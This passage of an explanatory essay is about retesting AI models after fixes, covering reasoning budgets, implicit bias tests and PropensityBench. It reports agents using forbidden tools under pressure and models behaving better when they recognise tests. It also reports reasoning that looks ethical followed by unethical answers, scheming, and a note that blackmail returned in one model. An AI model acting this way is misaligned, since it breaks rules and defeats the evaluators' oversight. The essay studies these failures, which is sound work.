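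### Four stand-ins for a deadline

Most leading models can write out reasoning before they answer. Developers can often limit this reasoning or switch it off. They can also keep the reasoning as it is and change only the prompt.

| Change | What it shares with a human deadline | What it does not share |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | The model loses the steps in which it could correct a first answer | It still processes the whole question through all its layers, so it may correct an error before it writes anything |
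| Small reasoning budget | Any correction has to fit into fewer steps | The model may write shorter reasoning from the start, whereas a deadline can interrupt a person midway |
| Distracting context | Irrelevant material competes with the question, as the crosses did | The model can draw on the prompt at every step, so it has nothing to memorize |
| Stated urgency | The prompt contains the words a hurried person would hear | The model has as much computation available as before |

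Telling a model to hurry is the poorest substitute for real time pressure. According to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers measure time pressure by comparing the time available with the time a task requires, and telling a model to hurry changes neither. But *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested wrote less when the prompt sounded urgent. Their accuracy hardly changed on easy questions and rose in five of six models on a set of hard science questions, which we would not expect of hurried people. In the negotiations described in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models closed more deals when each turn carried a reminder to act with urgency than when it carried a countdown of the time left.

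Taking away reasoning is closer to what Boissin did, but it makes models worse at many things besides whatever a fix corrected. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four similar questions, and scored how reliably each model got a whole group right. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% with a high reasoning setting and 8.0% with no reasoning. A low setting recovered 78% of the difference. The effect also depends heavily on the task. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's setting from high to low reduced its score from 97.5% to 55.1% on math and symbol problems, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images.

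A tester who turns off a corrected model's reasoning also needs to ask neutral questions, as Boissin did. If the model agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 but also no longer answers 6 when nobody suggests a wrong answer, it may just have become bad at subtraction.

No published study seems to test the same model before and after a fix, with reasoning on and off each time, or to add a distraction comparable to the crosses. Karvonen and Marks added company details to their hiring prompts, but those details could have acted as cues. The closest evidence comes from tests of social bias in finished models.

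### Stereotypes in word lists

GPT-4 did well on direct tests of bias. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then tested it indirectly. They adapted the sorting task that psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people. The model reads a shuffled list of words, such as school subjects, and writes either "girl" or "boy" after each one. The score is

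$$\frac{\text{humanities words paired with "girl"}}{\text{all humanities words}} + \frac{\text{science words paired with "boy"}}{\text{all science words}} - 1.$$

The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype and 0 if the pairings show no overall tendency. In one example, GPT-4 paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models trained to align with human values. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast between direct and indirect tests in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 on medical versions of the word test.

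However, a high score on the word lists is not clearly a failure. The lists have no right answers, and a model that must attach a gender to "physics" could reasonably read the task as asking for common associations, which is close to asking for stereotypes. Bai and colleagues' second test is more convincing because the model has to make a decision. The model invents profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Bias in such decisions was weaker than in the word lists but also appeared on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

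In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

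The Claude result is the most informative, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, whereas the first row compares two OpenAI models. Claude's score was more than three times as high without reasoning, as one would expect if its fair answers depended on an override. But Apsel and Jones point out that the reasoning might instead lead to a fair answer from the start, with no stereotyped answer to suppress. They suggest examining the reasoning to find out which.

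Reasoning did not weaken every association. The word "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, and the models' associations with such words were no weaker with reasoning. Among the stereotypes, reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt most. It had almost no effect on the skin tone stereotype, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses. Reasoning may therefore help only when the model recognizes that the task is about prejudice. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a related effect, in which ChatGPT gave biased associations but pointed out the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. This loosely resembles the second answer in Boissin's two-response method.

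### Before and after alignment

None of these comparisons shows what the alignment training did, because the researchers tested only models that had already been through it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Both models are now very old, but the design is still useful. The researchers first asked the models directly about African Americans. They then gave the models short texts in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

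They rated the adjectives the models favored from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For African Americans, the average rating rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it did not change significantly (−1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5).

This is masking but not a relapse, because the prejudice about dialect never went away. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They also write that models trained on human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their own comparison found no significant increase. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback, so the feedback may not explain the whole improvement on the direct questions.

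Alignment can also make results on indirect tests worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found more implicit bias in aligned models than in their unaligned counterparts. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that this keeps the models' safeguards from activating. If they are right, the training taught the models to avoid stereotypes about race but made them worse at detecting when race was involved.

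### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Reading a model's written reasoning may be an unreliable way to check a fix, even if the model's corrections take place there. A 2024 workshop paper, *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models*, tests whether fine-tuning reduces bad behavior or merely conceals it, using role-playing exercises designed to bring the behavior out. Some fine-tuned models stopped writing reasoning, while others wrote reasoning that seemed ethical and then gave an unethical answer. An explicit rebuttal of the harmful request nearly eliminated this mismatch in later turns and worked much better than a polite refusal.

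The mismatch alone is not evidence of an intention to deceive, although the paper calls it "reason-based deception". Kelly and colleagues found the reverse mismatch on harmless tasks. Of 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure, most by small models, 42 had the correct result in the working but a different final answer. Role-play is also a doubtful way to test for such an intention, because a prompt that sets up an unethical character may amount to a request for unethical behavior.

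Good reasoning from a model is not enough to show that a fix worked, so testers have to score its final answer or action. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its hiring decisions did not reveal that race and gender affected the decisions.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break safety rules under pressure. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous, for instance because it gets around a computer system's access controls. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its own fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages about one of six pressures, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat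 to replace the agent. The score is the share of runs in which the agent uses the dangerous tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

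Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were about one percentage point apart without pressure and up to 66 points apart with it. A developer choosing among them could not have predicted the larger gap from the first column.

The effect of the pressure itself is harder to judge, because an agent under pressure also has many more chances to fail. It gets up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, and if it safely gives up on the task, the next message arrives anyway. Suppose an agent had a 5% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of these 13 rounds, whatever the messages said. Its score would be 5% without pressure and

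$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$$

with it, much like GPT-4o's. Some of the results do suggest that the messages matter. In GPT-4o, over 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after one. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would show how much of the increase is due to the pressure.

The deadlines in these messages also work differently from Boissin's. They range from more than six months away to less than an hour, but the agent always gets the same number of turns, so a shorter deadline doesn't reduce its opportunity to deliberate. A deadline gives the agent a reason to break the rule, as the financial losses do, and all six pressures had broadly similar effects. This makes *PropensityBench* more like a study of employees tempted to cut corners than a study of people answering in three seconds. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the agents whether they were allowed to use the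 forbidden tool, the agents answered "no" over 99% of the time. Morewedge's video group was similarly better at naming biases than at avoiding them.

Renaming the tool made o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 less cautious than pressure had. In one scenario, the researchers replaced a name that referred to forcing privilege escalation with one that referred to enabling direct log access. The tool still did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it by name and described the harm. The models' caution evidently depended partly on alarming words.

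The study tested all 12 models only in their finished form, so it doesn't show whether pressure undoes a fix. To find out, researchers could run the same scenarios on a model before and after safety training, and on a version given an equal amount of unrelated training.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Rewording a question is the simplest retest, and Kelly and colleagues combined it with repetition. They wrote 136 groups of four questions. Each group had an original and three variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole group right if it answered each question four times. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

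It would be easy to read the drop from about 97% to 86% as the effect of rewording, but the variants were about as hard as the originals. Among the 12 best models, the two differed by at most 4.5 points. Most of the drop comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are right, the score for a group is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

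A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers has an accuracy of 96%. For the question with the mistake, $c_j = 5$ and the fraction is 5/15, so the group's score is only 33%. The questions were also unusually likely to produce errors, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly.

The study does show that errors can be specific to one wording. Most of the 12 best models' failures involved only one question in a group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined, so a developer who had tested only those three would have thought the models nearly perfect.

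Some models also overlooked the change in a question and answered the familiar version. Overlooking changes and accepting false premises together accounted for 8% of wrong answers. Testers should look for overlooked changes after a fix, because a model fine-tuned on a well-known puzzle may have learned the answer without the reasoning behind it. Even the best models make occasional mistakes, so a single wrong answer after a fix doesn't show that the failure has returned. The tester should therefore put the same rewordings to the original model and a comparison model, several times each.

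### When the model recognizes the test

One weakness of all these retests is that the model may recognize them as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models were also well above chance. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and if it does, it may not behave differently.

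Models sometimes mention unprompted that they seem to be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one alignment evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Researchers can also use probes to look for recognition, but the probes may respond to the format of test prompts instead.

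Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. Bai and colleagues note that Americans express strong support for equal opportunities at work but still behave differently when deciding whom to hire or sit next to. This is one reason to use indirect measures and to hide a study's purpose, as Sellier did with the racing case. People may want to look unprejudiced, but a model can behave better in tests without any such motive, because its developers may have trained it to behave well mostly on prompts that resemble tests.

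Recognition can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real use and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share $q$ of the test cases, its measured failure rate is

$$(1 - q) \times 10\%.$$

If training only raised $q$ from 50% to 90%, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 1%, but the model would still misbehave in 10% of real cases.

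Something like this may have happened in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that *The Evaluation Differential* discusses. Training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests. Researchers could estimate how much by suppressing the internal signs of recognition in both the original and trained models, then retesting them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing such signs brought back some of the blackmail.
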